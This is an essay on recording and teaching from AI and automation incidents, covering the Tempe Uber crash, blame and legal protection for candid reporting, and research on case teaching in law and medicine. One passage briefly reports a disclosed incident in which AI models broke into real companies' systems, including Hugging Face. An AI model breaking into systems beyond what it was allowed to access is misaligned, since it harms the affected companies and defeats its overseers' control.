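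The causal version also leaves out the claim that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. The NTSB supports this claim with a calculation that such a driver would have had two to four seconds. But Volvo's emergency braking would probably have prevented the crash too, and better software might have as well. Saying "this would have prevented it" about only one factor makes it look like *the* cause. The writer should say it about all of the factors or none, and a short record doesn't have room for all of them.

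The record does not mention methamphetamine because the NTSB found only that drugs had "possibly" affected the woman's judgment. Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the software would have had the same difficulty with any of them, sober or not.

Leaving out the official probable cause is more debatable. An editor who follows the database's rules has a good reason to include an official finding. But the blame version quotes only the first sentence of the finding. The next sentence lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers, and its failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. The NTSB does not assign fault, but a reader who doesn't know that may well take "probable cause" for a verdict. An editor who keeps the finding should include both sentences.

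The rest of the causal version is new, and other companies can use it to check whether their software loses track of an object when its label changes, which existing safeguards they have switched off, and how often anyone looks at the video.

A reader could object, with some justification, that this version simply moves the blame from the driver to Uber. It omits Uber's reasons for switching off the braking, so the decision looks reckless. The Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's own, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. It also leaves out Arizona's light regulation of such tests, which the NTSB listed as a contributing factor. These omissions are hard to avoid at this length, and they are the best argument for a supplement.

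### A template for a teaching supplement

A supplement of a page or two can hold what the record cannot. It should have five parts:

1. A timeline, with what the people involved could know at each point.
2. The contributing factors, with the evidence for each and how confident the writer is.
3. At least one rival explanation, and the evidence that would decide between it and the writer's own.
4. The lesson, with the conditions under which it applies and some under which it doesn't.
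5. The corrective action that anyone took, and its result, including "unknown".

The rest of this section fills in the template for Tempe.

**Timeline**

| When | What happened | What people could know at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to February 2018 | Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. | Phone use was a recurring problem. Uber usually checked video only after somebody reported a driver. |
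| September to October 2017 | Uber went from two people per car to one. | A new tablet had made note-taking easier, and smaller crews let Uber run more cars. |
| By March 2018 | Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. | Jaywalkers were common. In only two of 37 earlier crashes and incidents had the test car hit something. |
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The radar detected the woman. | The driver was looking down, and the car gave no alert. |
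| 1.2 seconds before | The software predicted a collision and held back from hard braking. | The car still gave no alert. |
| 0.2 seconds before | A warning sounded. | The driver had already looked up, but too late to stop. |

The right-hand column should include both facts that pointed to the danger and facts that made it look small. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote after the investigation that the events were "predictable except for the exact time and place". The 18 phone cases give that view some support because they predate the crash. The 50,000 uneventful trips help explain why people at Uber may not have expected one. The record should give readers both sets of facts so they can judge Landsberg's claim, instead of deciding for them by saying that Uber "should have known".

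**Contributing factors**

| Factor | Evidence | Confidence that it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was looking at her phone | An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond | High |
| The Volvo's emergency braking was off | In Volvo's simulations, it prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the rest | High |
| The software discarded earlier positions and did not expect jaywalkers | In Uber's simulation, revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact | High |
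| Uber used one person per car | A second person might have seen the woman or discouraged phone use, but nobody tested this | Moderate |
| Uber seldom checked its video | Investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed this driver's video before the crash | Moderate |
| The pedestrian had taken drugs | The level in her blood suggested impairment, but its effect on her decision is uncertain | Low to moderate |
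| A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath | The city replaced it with rocks after the crash, but nobody knows how the woman got there | Low |

The grades are judgments, so the writer should mention what might lower them. Volvo's simulations assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo designed the pedestrian braking for speeds up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed in the crash. "High" still seems fair because a British research group then staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Uber's simulation is slightly weaker evidence about any single fault because Uber had changed several parts of the software at once.

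The last row of the table does not appear in the NTSB's statement of probable cause, which is a good reason to read the factual part of an investigation report as well as its conclusions.

**Rival explanation**

The obvious alternative explanation is that one driver behaved badly and the arrangements were otherwise adequate. She knew that Uber prohibited phone use, and she looked away from the road many times on that trip. If this explanation is right, dismissing such drivers would largely solve the problem.

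Uber had caught 18 other drivers doing the same thing, although it seldom checked. That counts against the rival explanation. The NTSB also cites decades of research finding that people monitor automation badly, and do worse when it rarely fails. The driver had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. Still, 18 known cases can't show how common the behaviour was, just as a collection of failures can't show an error rate. A random sample of video from ordinary shifts would be much better evidence. If it showed nearly all the other drivers watching the road, the rival explanation would be much more plausible.

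**The lesson and its conditions**

The lesson could read: "When a company removes an automatic safeguard and relies on a person to catch rare failures, that person's attention will eventually lapse. The company should keep the safeguard or check the person's attention while the system is running."

The lesson applies where failures are rare, the person has only seconds to act, and nothing else will stop the harm. It probably applies in part to the clerk in the benefits office, who approves one fraud flag after another and rarely sees a bad one. But the clerk has minutes to act, so a rule that makes staff check the claim before stopping payment could work there, though it would be useless in a car. The lesson doesn't apply to a driverless taxi with nobody on board to watch, although the software fault might still be relevant.

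Writing the conditions down also exposes lessons that are too broad. "Humans must stay in the loop" would be a poor lesson from Tempe, where a human was already in the loop, as planned.

**Corrective action and result**

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018 with many changes. It kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, after moving its own radars to another frequency. It rewrote the software to remember an object's earlier positions and to expect jaywalkers, and it removed the one-second delay. It put two people in each car and added a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. These are mostly strong actions, because they alter the system. Uber also made drivers sign a separate phone policy, which is a weak action.

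The evidence on results is limited. The simulation suggests that the new software would have prevented this particular crash. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. That was too little driving to show whether the cars had become less likely to kill someone.

The record should list recommendations separately from changes. The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. NHTSA (2020) replied by letter the following March. The record should list that letter as a response, and should list a result only once companies have to do something differently.

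## Dealing with responsibility and legal risk

In 2019, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for a criminal case against Uber over the Tempe crash. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years' probation. Prosecutors charged nobody for switching off the Volvo's emergency braking or for cutting the crew to one.

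Investigators needed candid answers from the driver and the company, but the driver risked prison by giving them and the company risked a lawsuit. Safety researchers have argued for decades about how much to protect people in this position, and the argument now matters for AI.

### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe driver, who did not yet face charges. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or on purpose.

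One of Elish's two main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators also had no direct reading of a crucial water level. They inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early press coverage focused on human error, and one Associated Press story mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end.

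Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that they received most of the blame even though designers, managers and regulators had shaped what the operators could see and do.

The Tempe driver fits this description only partly, since an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. The clerk in the invented benefits case fits it better, because the screen and the office rules left little choice, yet anyone who asks who stopped the disabled man's money will find the clerk's name on the form.

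People sometimes blame the company rather than the person closest to the incident. Richards and colleagues found that Tesla crashes involving emergency vehicles led to more criticism of the company than other crashes did. One journalist pointed out that a collision with a police car was the third of its kind, and asked why Tesla could sell an unfinished product. Repetition may have made the difference, because several similar crashes look more like the result of a faulty car than a careless driver. Companies can also blame each other. When critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under invented names, its publisher replied that an outside supplier had promised that humans wrote them.

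### The case for protecting people who speak

Sidney Dekker, who helped run the building-site experiment with three accident reports, is a leading advocate of "just culture". The psychologist James Reason had used the term for a workplace where people report errors freely and know the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Dekker worries more about who draws that line. In his restorative version, people start by asking who has been hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet those needs.

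Neither version excuses everything, but staff may not know that. Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023), in *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted*, interviewed 20 doctors, medical students and managers at an English hospital trust. Only three had heard of just culture, and two senior doctors who led investigations had not. Many of the junior doctors and students feared an investigation whatever its result. Four interviewees mentioned Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician convicted of manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died.

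Fear is probably only one reason people stay quiet. In a national staff survey that Tasker and colleagues cite, 25.1% of respondents did not feel secure about raising concerns over unsafe care, while 40.6% lacked confidence that their organisation would address them. If an organisation stopped punishing people but still ignored their reports, reporting might not increase much.

McGregor applied the argument to AI in June 2026, saying that safety comes from a blameless culture in which the first occurrence of a failure is "an opportunity to learn, not an occasion for punishment". On this view, people in aviation report failures because they know that the system exists to prevent a recurrence. Because McGregor specifies the first occurrence, the argument gives much less protection to a company whose product fails in the same way for the third time.

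### Blame in a system built for learning

Many incident reports blame somebody, even when an organisation collects them to learn. In *Nature of Blame in Patient Safety Incident Reports*, Cooper, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed 2,148 randomly selected reports from a national database for England and Wales. About two thirds came from family practices and most of the rest from community nursing. The researchers counted blame when the writer of a report judged a person to be at fault, and did not count criticism of equipment or procedures.

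Blame appeared in 975 reports (45%). The writers blamed somebody else in 894 of these and themselves in only 28.

One report describes a hospital doctor who disconnected a terminally ill patient's pain-relief pump. It calls this "TOTALLY UNACCEPTABLE" and lists the doctor's failings. Cooper and colleagues point out that the report does not mention whether the department was busy or whether the doctor had suitable training.

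Report writers blamed other people most often when the incident involved planning a patient's discharge (27 of 33 reports, or 82%). The figure was 62% for referrals and 18% for pressure ulcers. Discharges and referrals usually pass a patient from one team to another, which may partly explain the difference, because the writer can see the other team's mistake but not the conditions that led to it. AI incidents often involve a similar division. For example, a benefits office sees that the system produced a wrong flag, while the vendor sees that the office acted on the flag without checking it.

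Asking for contributing factors does not seem to keep blame out of a report. Writers blamed another person in 56% of the reports that gave an organisational factor, such as staffing, as the main contributing factor, compared with 36% of the reports that gave no contributing factors.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that analysing incident reports is unlikely to improve safety without a blame-free culture. Their study can't establish this because it didn't measure whether any report led to an improvement. It also covers only incidents that somebody chose to report or was required to report. But it is good evidence that calling a system a learning system doesn't stop people from using it to accuse each other.

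### Where "no blame" goes wrong

*Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2009), by Wachter and Pronovost, is the best-known case for limiting the blameless approach. It argued that hospitals should add some personal accountability. Claims Journal's *Preventing Medical Errors* (2009) reports that the two doctors started from an estimated 100,000 deaths a year in the United States from infections caught during treatment. Hospitals had made their systems safer and counselled staff, yet some staff persistently failed to wash their hands. The two doctors suggested penalties for four common, avoidable failures of this kind, and "no blame" for other errors.

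Their argument makes sense where a rule clearly saves lives, everyone knows it, and following it is easy. A doctor who ignores such a rule every day is doing so deliberately. Few rules for using AI meet that standard yet. A law firm could reasonably discipline a lawyer who repeatedly files AI-drafted briefs without opening the cited cases, as long as the firm provides a database for finding them. It would be much harder to justify punishing an engineer for failing to predict how a new model would behave.

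A strict ban on blame can also damage the investigation. Sherratt and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of No Blame Ideology*, studied 34 simulated interviews by construction safety experts. The interviewers were reluctant to explore what the people involved had done and decided, so they asked about objects, paperwork and procedures, which they could criticise without upsetting anybody. The researchers call this "New Blame". At its extreme, an accident is treated as if it were an act of God, for which nobody is responsible and from which nothing can be learned.

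The researchers noticed this pattern in simulated interviews while studying cognitive bias, so it still needs testing in real investigations. But it is plausible, and AI is especially convenient to criticise because a model has no career that criticism could damage. If an interviewer in the benefits office avoids asking what the clerk did, the office may never learn that the screen showed no reason for the warning.

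### People who were harmed

Blameless inquiries can fail the people who were hurt, even if they produce good safety lessons. For *Humanizing processes after harm Part 1* (2024), Ramsey, Sheard and colleagues interviewed 42 people with experience of investigations in English healthcare, including 18 patients and relatives. The patients and families were cautiously hopeful at first, but found they lacked the power, knowledge and support to take part properly. Organisations' fear of lawsuits left the needs of patients and families unmet, which led some of them to sue. The study can't show how often this happens, partly because the researchers found some participants through charities and social media. Still, it suggests that companies that stay silent to reduce their legal risk may end up provoking lawsuits.

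Inviting people to take part may not be enough. Dutch law requires healthcare organisations to involve patients or their families when they investigate a serious incident. *Epistemic injustice in incident investigations*, by Kok, Grit and colleagues, describes how the investigation team still decides which questions matter, whom to interview and in what order. It cites an earlier Dutch study in which the professionals' account prevailed whenever a family contradicted it. The man who lost his flat might know that he had told the office about his move twice, but a team that asks only how the software works would miss this.

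Richards and colleagues, who are concerned about powerful companies, conclude that having a known responsible party does not make accountability more likely. One known organisation had both developed and deployed the system in about 45% of the incidents they studied, but in only 33% of the 48 incidents with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response.

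This comparison is weaker than it looks because the figures measure public outcry more than accountability. If nobody knows who made a deepfake, its maker can't issue an official response, so the tags in these cases mostly mark reactions from other people, such as the parents, police and lawmakers who responded when fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school.

Their closer look at individual cases is more persuasive, though it covers very few incidents. They found seven incidents that drew a response and in which a company had harmed users of a system it both built and ran. In three of them, officials held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data laws. Most of the other responses were minor, such as a statement or the temporary removal of a feature. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused users, but opened an inquiry within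 a month when a later incident harmed another organisation.

Accountability can also produce changes that safety researchers want. After three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, Detroit's police added safeguards to their use of facial recognition.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating frightened employees and large companies alike. The case for protection is strongest for nurses, pilots and clerks, who know things nobody else does and can lose their livelihoods by saying them. Aviation protects such people but still requires airlines to compensate the families of dead passengers. An AI company can likewise promise its engineers a blameless review and still owe an explanation, and perhaps money, to the people its product harmed.

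### Why candour is a legal risk

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Suppose an engineer at the benefits office's vendor writes, "We have seen the system treat a change of address as fraud before." The next investigator needs this information, but the claimant's lawyer can use it as evidence that the product was defective and that the vendor knew.

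McGregor thinks this is why companies have not contributed to shared incident databases as their founders hoped. An incident report documents harm, which is what a claimant has to prove. The legal risk increased in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. About two thousand similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. Many companies instead keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which are useful but do not mention harm.

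Disclosing an incident can also expose a company to questions from regulators. The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission could hardly have ignored models that had broken into real companies' systems, but a company that had kept a similar case secret would have faced no questions about it, at least for a while. Even when a company promises its staff a blameless review, a regulator or jury can still assign blame.

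Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect, though courts may admit it for other purposes. Many courts don't extend this protection to the analysis that led to the improvement. The vendor could therefore face less legal risk from correcting its software than from writing down why the correction was necessary.

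### Four ways to protect an honest account

**Immunity for reporters.** Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so reports do not go directly to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will normally waive a fine or suspension if the person sent a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person had no other recorded violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or conduct that shows incompetence.

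This protection gives people a concrete reason to report, and the exclusions limit abuse. However, it protects individuals from the regulator and does little for a company that fears a lawsuit. Anonymity would also be harder in AI because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so many readers could identify the source of a detailed report.

American law bars claimants from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can still use the underlying facts, including the investigators' factual reports. The NTSB can thus publish its view of the causes without settling who should pay. This seems the best model for serious AI incidents, but it requires an official investigator, which AI mostly lacks.

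**Privilege for safety analysis.** The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals send analyses of errors to approved patient safety organisations. Claimants generally can't obtain these analyses, but they can obtain the patient's medical records, because the act does not protect documents that exist for other purposes. There have been disputes over which documents are protected. In 2017, Florida's supreme court decided that the privilege did not cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. A similar law for AI would have to specify how the privilege applies to mandatory incident reports.

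McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. In the benefits case, the vendor's lawyers might study the file and send the engineers one line: "The system must not treat a change of address alone as a sign of fraud." McGregor is now working with Arcadia Impact on how to organise this.

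A company could start doing this tomorrow, without a new law. But its engineers would receive a rule without the reasons for it, and might remove it two years later because it seemed pointless. Other companies and the man who lost his flat would learn nothing.

The legal protection is also uncertain. Courts protect requests for legal advice and documents that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, but involving a lawyer does not make every document confidential. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a security firm to report on the causes. A court ordered the bank to hand over the report in 2020 because the bank would have needed a very similar report for business reasons anyway. A court could easily order a company to disclose a document whose main purpose is to improve a product.

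The NTSB rule and the hospital privilege both sensibly protect the analysis while leaving the facts available to people who were harmed. An AI law could do the same by protecting a company's causal analysis only if the company sends it to an independent body that can publish the lesson. Logs, prompts and test results would stay open to discovery. Without the publication condition, the public would give up evidence without getting the lesson in return.

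McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because governments already coordinate data on software vulnerabilities and companies object less to it. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of AI incidents and seek a path to federal reporting. Starting with security is politically realistic. It would cover a model that breaks into another company's systems, but not a wrongful arrest or a stopped benefit payment, so harms to people with the least power would probably have to wait.

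### When a record should name somebody

Naming an organisation and naming an individual have different costs. A reader needs the vendor's name to find out whether their own office uses the same software. They rarely need the clerk's name for anything. The following rule seems to suit a public record:

1. Name an organisation if reliable sources show that it built or ran the system, or controlled a condition that contributed to the harm. Use "allegedly" where its role is in dispute.
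2. Describe an individual by role. Use a name only if readers need it to understand or check the case, and either an official finding establishes deliberate harm or concealment, or good evidence shows that the person had senior authority over a decision that contributed.
3. If the record mentions what a frontline worker did wrong, also mention what that person could see and who set the conditions. If nobody knows, write that.

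Under the rule, the Tempe record would refer to "Uber" and "the safety driver", even though the driver's name is in the court records. The record of the benefits case would name the city and the vendor but not the clerk. If a court has convicted a fraudster of using a deepfake, the record may name the fraudster, and it should also name any platform whose decisions helped the fraud spread.

Naming companies may discourage some from disclosing incidents. Noting in the record that the company itself reported the incident can reduce this effect a little. Leaving out the name would be worse, because customers could not tell that the warning applied to them.

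### Keeping discipline out of the inquiry

An organisation sometimes has to discipline a person it also needs to learn from. Different people should handle the disciplinary process and the learning review, and they should share the logs and documents but not what staff said in learning interviews. If those interviews are used for discipline, staff interviewed later will hear about it and may hold back.

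*A Guide to High-Quality Incident Information Collection from Interviews*, from CSRA, a construction safety research group at the University of Colorado, recommends that interviewers never discuss discipline and never promise that there will be no consequences. It also recommends asking "what" and "how" instead of "why", which can sound like an accusation. An interviewer who wants to know why the clerk did not check the claim could ask, "What did the screen show you, and what could you do next?" This question still addresses the clerk's conduct, whereas the interviewers in Sherratt and colleagues' study tended to avoid the subject of conduct.

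Refusing to promise immunity is honest, but it will make some people cautious. An organisation can reassure them by publishing a short list, in advance, of what leads to discipline. The list might include intending harm, hiding evidence, and repeatedly breaking a known rule that the organisation had made easy to follow. It should not include the severity of the result, because of outcome bias. It should apply to managers too, since an executive who hides test results before a launch has done something worse than a clerk who approves a bad flag.

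For cases in between, investigators often use a substitution test, in which they ask whether another competent person in the same position with the same information might well have done the same. If several of the clerk's colleagues would have approved the flag, replacing the clerk will not protect the next claimant. The colleagues should answer without knowing about the lost flat.

A court may be able to demand interview notes, so an interviewer should get legal advice first and not promise more secrecy than the law provides. In a small benefits office, the same manager may have to interview staff about an incident and decide whether to discipline them. That manager could ask a neighbouring city to conduct the interviews, or at least finish writing down the causes before deciding whether anyone deserves a warning.

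## What case teaching has achieved in law, medicine and business

Once an organisation has an honest account of an incident, somebody still has to teach from it. Law, medicine and business have trained people with written cases for decades, and Harvard did much to spread the practice. Its law school began teaching with cases in 1870, its business school in 1920 and its medical school in 1985. David Garvin, a Harvard business professor, visited classes at all three for *Making the Case* (Harvard Magazine, 2003). The article describes three quite different ways of teaching, because lawyers, managers and doctors need different skills.

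Researchers in medical education often grade evidence about teaching on Donald Kirkpatrick's four-level scale. Level 1 covers whether people liked the teaching, and level 2 whether their knowledge or attitudes changed. Level 3 covers whether they behave differently at work, and level 4 whether results improve, such as patients' health. People who teach from AI incidents want changes at levels 3 and 4, but almost all the research on case teaching measures nothing above level 2.

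### Law

A law school case is a court's written opinion, usually from an appeal. A judge writes it to settle a dispute, and a professor later picks it for a casebook.

Christopher Columbus Langdell, who became dean of Harvard Law School in 1870, thought of law as a science and of appeal decisions as its specimens. Until then, students had memorised textbooks and recited them in class. Langdell gave them a collection of contract cases with a two-page introduction and expected them to work out the principles for themselves. Many were outraged, and enrolment fell from 165 to 117 in three years. But by 1920 his method dominated legal education in the United States.

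The professor usually begins by picking a student without warning and asking for the facts. Davis (2009) quotes Langdell asking one student to state the facts of *Payne v. Cave*, another to give the plaintiff's argument, and a third to say whether he agreed. Modern professors tend to assign several cases that seem to conflict, then ask about "hypotheticals" (invented variations on the facts). Garvin cites a Harvard professor who thought the ideal hypothetical was one line long and depended on a single fact. Classes seldom end with a clear summary, and students often leave puzzled about what they have learned.

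What they practise is telling similar cases apart, which is also a useful skill for anyone who reads AI incident records. In *Mata v. Avianca*, where lawyers filed precedents that ChatGPT had invented, a class could consider these variations:

- Suppose the firm's legal database had covered all federal cases.
- Suppose the lawyer had known that ChatGPT was not a search engine, but had only an hour left to file.
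- Suppose the tool had linked each precedent to its full text.

Each hypothetical changes one condition, and students consider whether the invented precedents would still have reached the court. The UK AI Security Institute similarly replayed its July 2026 incident with different instructions, but a law class can't rerun its case and has to settle the answer by argument.

Judicial opinions are a poor model for causal lessons, mostly because judges write them to justify a decision about who is liable for a harm that has already happened. Judges include the facts that bear on that decision, so an opinion can be accurate and still leave out most of what an engineer would want to know. Courts do consider causes, but only to decide whether the defendant's breach caused the harm in question.

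Suppose the man who lost his flat had sued the benefits office. The court might hold that the office had to hear from him before stopping his payments. That comes close to the right lesson, since the rule of stopping payments first caused much of the harm. But the court would have no particular reason to mention that the clerk's screen showed a warning without an explanation, so a vendor reading the opinion would not learn to change it.

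The selection of cases is also a problem. An appeal opinion exists only if someone sued, the parties didn't settle and the loser appealed. Professors then choose the opinions in which the law is hardest to apply, which is sensible for teaching law but has nothing to do with how instructive the accident was. Appeal courts also mostly accept the trial court's findings of fact, so students get little practice in establishing what happened.

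The best-known critique of the method is *Educating Lawyers*, a 2007 report by the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, an American body that studies education. The report covered 16 law schools in the United States and Canada. Researchers did the field work in the 1999–2000 academic year, according to the Carnegie Foundation's *Legal Education Study*. In *The Carnegie Foundation's Educating Lawyers* (2011), Wegner, one of the report's five authors, summarised its observation that law schools quickly taught students the standards of legal thinking but relied heavily on one method to do it.

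According to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Higher Ed, the method does not connect legal conclusions with real situations and "full-dimensional people". Some classes discussed social needs and justice, but almost always as an afterthought. This would be a serious gap in teaching about AI incidents, because students could argue skilfully about whether the benefits office broke the law while hardly mentioning the man, or what the clerk could have done differently.

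The complaint was not new. The same foundation had published a study of the case method in 1914, and reading the two studies together gave Maxeiner (2007) "a sense of déjà vu". Law schools have kept the method through a century of criticism, but that is weak evidence that it works. They may keep it because it is cheap, since one professor with a casebook can teach a very large class.

None of this shows whether the method produces better lawyers. Carnegie's researchers studied how schools teach, so their findings are good evidence of what the classes leave out but not of how graduates perform. A controlled test would be difficult in the United States because almost every law student learns this way. Michael Meltsner, who directed Harvard's course in practical skills for first-year students, told Garvin that the method works very well for a narrow purpose. Students need separate courses or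 legal clinics to learn interviewing, negotiating, counselling clients and finding facts, the last of which is the skill an incident investigator needs most.

### Medicine in the classroom

Teachers usually write medical cases from the histories of real patients. At Harvard, groups of six to eight students received each case in five or six instalments. The first gave the patient's background and symptoms, the second gave the physical examination, and later ones covered the tests, diagnosis, treatment and outcome. After each instalment, the students discussed what could explain the findings so far and listed what they needed to look up. They read on their own for two days, then reported back before seeing the next instalment. The tutor spoke for perhaps 5 to 10% of the time, mostly to ask questions such as "Are you sure about that?"

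Students therefore have to commit themselves at each stage without knowing the ending, and they practise keeping several explanations open. The method requires many tutors, though. Harvard needed 300 to cover the first two years, with 165 students in each year.

Harvard's version is a form of problem-based learning, in which students largely decide what they need to study. In case-based learning, the teacher sets the goals in advance and guides the discussion more firmly. Most of the research below concerns case-based learning, which the studies define in many ways.

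Harvard chose its first group of students for the new curriculum at random, which allowed a fair comparison with those who took the old one. The two groups scored similarly on medical licensing examinations. Graduates of the new curriculum reported being more comfortable with people, more competent with patients' psychological and social problems, and more committed to careers in primary care and psychiatry. These self-reports are encouraging, but nobody observed the graduates treating patients.

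In the fullest early review, *The effectiveness of case-based learning in health professional education*, Thistlethwaite, Davies and colleagues (2012) examined 104 papers on students of medicine, nursing and related professions. They rated only 23 as higher quality. Of the 104 papers, 61% studied a single group of students with no comparison, and 75% took measurements only after the teaching. Most papers measured only the students' reactions, which were overwhelmingly favourable. Studies that compared what groups had learned mostly found no difference. The reviewers concluded that the evidence on learning is inconclusive.

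Even the favourable comparisons are hard to interpret. In one, the students who did better had received an extra hour of teaching. In another, marks rose on the topics that the cases covered but fell on those that lecturers taught as before. In a third, students who worked on a case about how cells use energy did better in the final assessment, but the case did not correct a common misconception about the subject. This last result is a concern for anyone who teaches from AI incidents, because managers may also have misconceptions, such as the belief that a human reviewer will catch whatever the system gets wrong.

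Newer reviews are more positive. *Academic Performance and Perceptions of Undergraduate Medical Students in Case-Based Learning* (Maia, Andrade and colleagues, 2023) combined 41 studies of 7,667 medical students. *Effectiveness of case-based learning in comparison to alternate learning methods* (Varma, Karuveettil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies across several health professions, 20 of which compared cases with lectures. ACU's guide for university teachers, *Case-based learning for professional practice*, also reports a 2025 review by Chen and colleagues of 11 randomised trials with 1,339 pharmacy students. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

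| What researchers measured | Source | Advantage of cases (95% confidence interval) | Kirkpatrick level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam scores, medical students | Maia and colleagues | 2.37 (1.25 to 3.49) | 2 |
| Exam scores, pharmacy students | Chen and colleagues | 0.58 | 2 |
| Critical thinking | Varma and colleagues | 0.75 (0.21 to 1.29) | 2 |
| Knowledge and comprehension | Varma and colleagues | 0.41 (0.20 to 0.62) | 2 |
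| Self-directed learning | Varma and colleagues | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.49) | 2 |
| Teamwork and communication | Varma and colleagues | 0.24 (−0.19 to 0.66) | 2 |
| Interest and motivation | Maia and colleagues | 0.79 (0.13 to 1.44) | 1 |

The first figure is too large to believe. If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 2.37 means that the average student taught with cases would beat about 99% of the others. Maia and colleagues themselves rate the certainty of this result as very low. *Teaching Modalities for Hyperbaric Oxygen Therapy Education*, a review of another area of medical teaching, described two effects above 2 as "implausibly large" and gave small samples and a lack of blinding as suspected causes. The same problems may well have inflated the figure here.

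The pharmacy figure of 0.58 is more believable. It would put the average student taught with cases ahead of about 72% of those taught with lectures, a worthwhile gain. But it is an average over quite different courses. *Effectiveness of case-based learning in medical and pharmacy education* pooled 21 trials and estimated that 93% of the variation between their results reflected real differences rather than chance. The share was 51% for the 11 pharmacy trials. A school that adopts case teaching therefore can't assume it will get the average benefit.

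The abstract by Varma and colleagues also reverses two results. It describes the gain in teamwork and communication as significant and the gain in knowledge as not significant, but only the confidence interval for teamwork includes zero. ACU's guide reports the results correctly, saying that case-based learning has not reliably improved teamwork, communication or problem-solving.

Almost all these studies involve students, whereas the people who need to learn from AI incidents mostly have jobs already. Vundum and Day (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Case-Based Learning for Medical Oncology Trainees*, looked for research on practising doctors who treat cancer. They found three seriously flawed studies with 111 participants in total. In the only randomised trial, the case group also received a slide summary of the course, so the trial tested cases combined with some ordinary teaching.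 Its exam results were compatible with no benefit. In another study, trainees' confidence rose by two points on a ten-point scale after a three-hour session built around simulated team meetings. The researchers asked whether trainees expected the session to change their practice but did not check whether it did.

Research on teaching prescribing also stops at improved knowledge. *Interprofessional Educational Interventions to Improve Pharmacological Knowledge and Prescribing Competency* found seven studies that used cases to teach mixed groups of health professionals. None reported any outcome beyond that, although prescriptions leave a written record that would be fairly easy to check.

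Students do not always enjoy cases either. In *Medical students' perceptions of the impact of case-based learning*, only 40% of 327 students were satisfied with their sessions, although 67% thought cases helped them understand medicine.

### The morbidity and mortality conference

Hospital doctors also hold morbidity and mortality conferences, regular meetings to discuss deaths and complications among their own patients. Island Health's *M&M Rounds Overview Guide* traces the practice to Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in the early twentieth century. These conferences are closer to an AI incident review than any other format in the three professions, because the case is recent, those attending know the ward where it happened, and some of them can change how the ward works.

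Clinicians from the department choose and present the case, and the presenter is often a trainee. The meeting then discusses what went wrong and what to do about it. Everyone knows the outcome from the start, because cases are usually chosen for their bad outcomes. Hindsight bias is therefore a greater danger than in a classroom where students learn the facts in stages. The doctor whose patient died may also be in the room.

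Hospitals don't agree on what the morbidity and mortality conference is for. *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies* (Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 151 directors of American training programmes in emergency medicine. Of these directors, 35% said the main aim was to discuss bad outcomes, 31% said it was to find errors in the system, and 17% said it was to find errors in doctors' thinking. A meeting held mainly to discuss a bad outcome can do that without anybody identifying a cause.

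Several hospitals have tried giving the conference more structure. Under the Ottawa model, departments are meant to choose suitable cases and look for both errors of thinking and problems in the system. Kwok, Calder and Barlow-Krelina (2017), in *Implementation of a structured hospital-wide morbidity and mortality rounds model*, found that doctors discussed both topics more after their hospital adopted it. The study covered 24 clinical groups and 1,584 physicians between January 2013 and June 2015. It shows that a template can change what doctors discuss in a meeting, but since it measured only discussion of topics the model required, it doesn't show any change in patient care.

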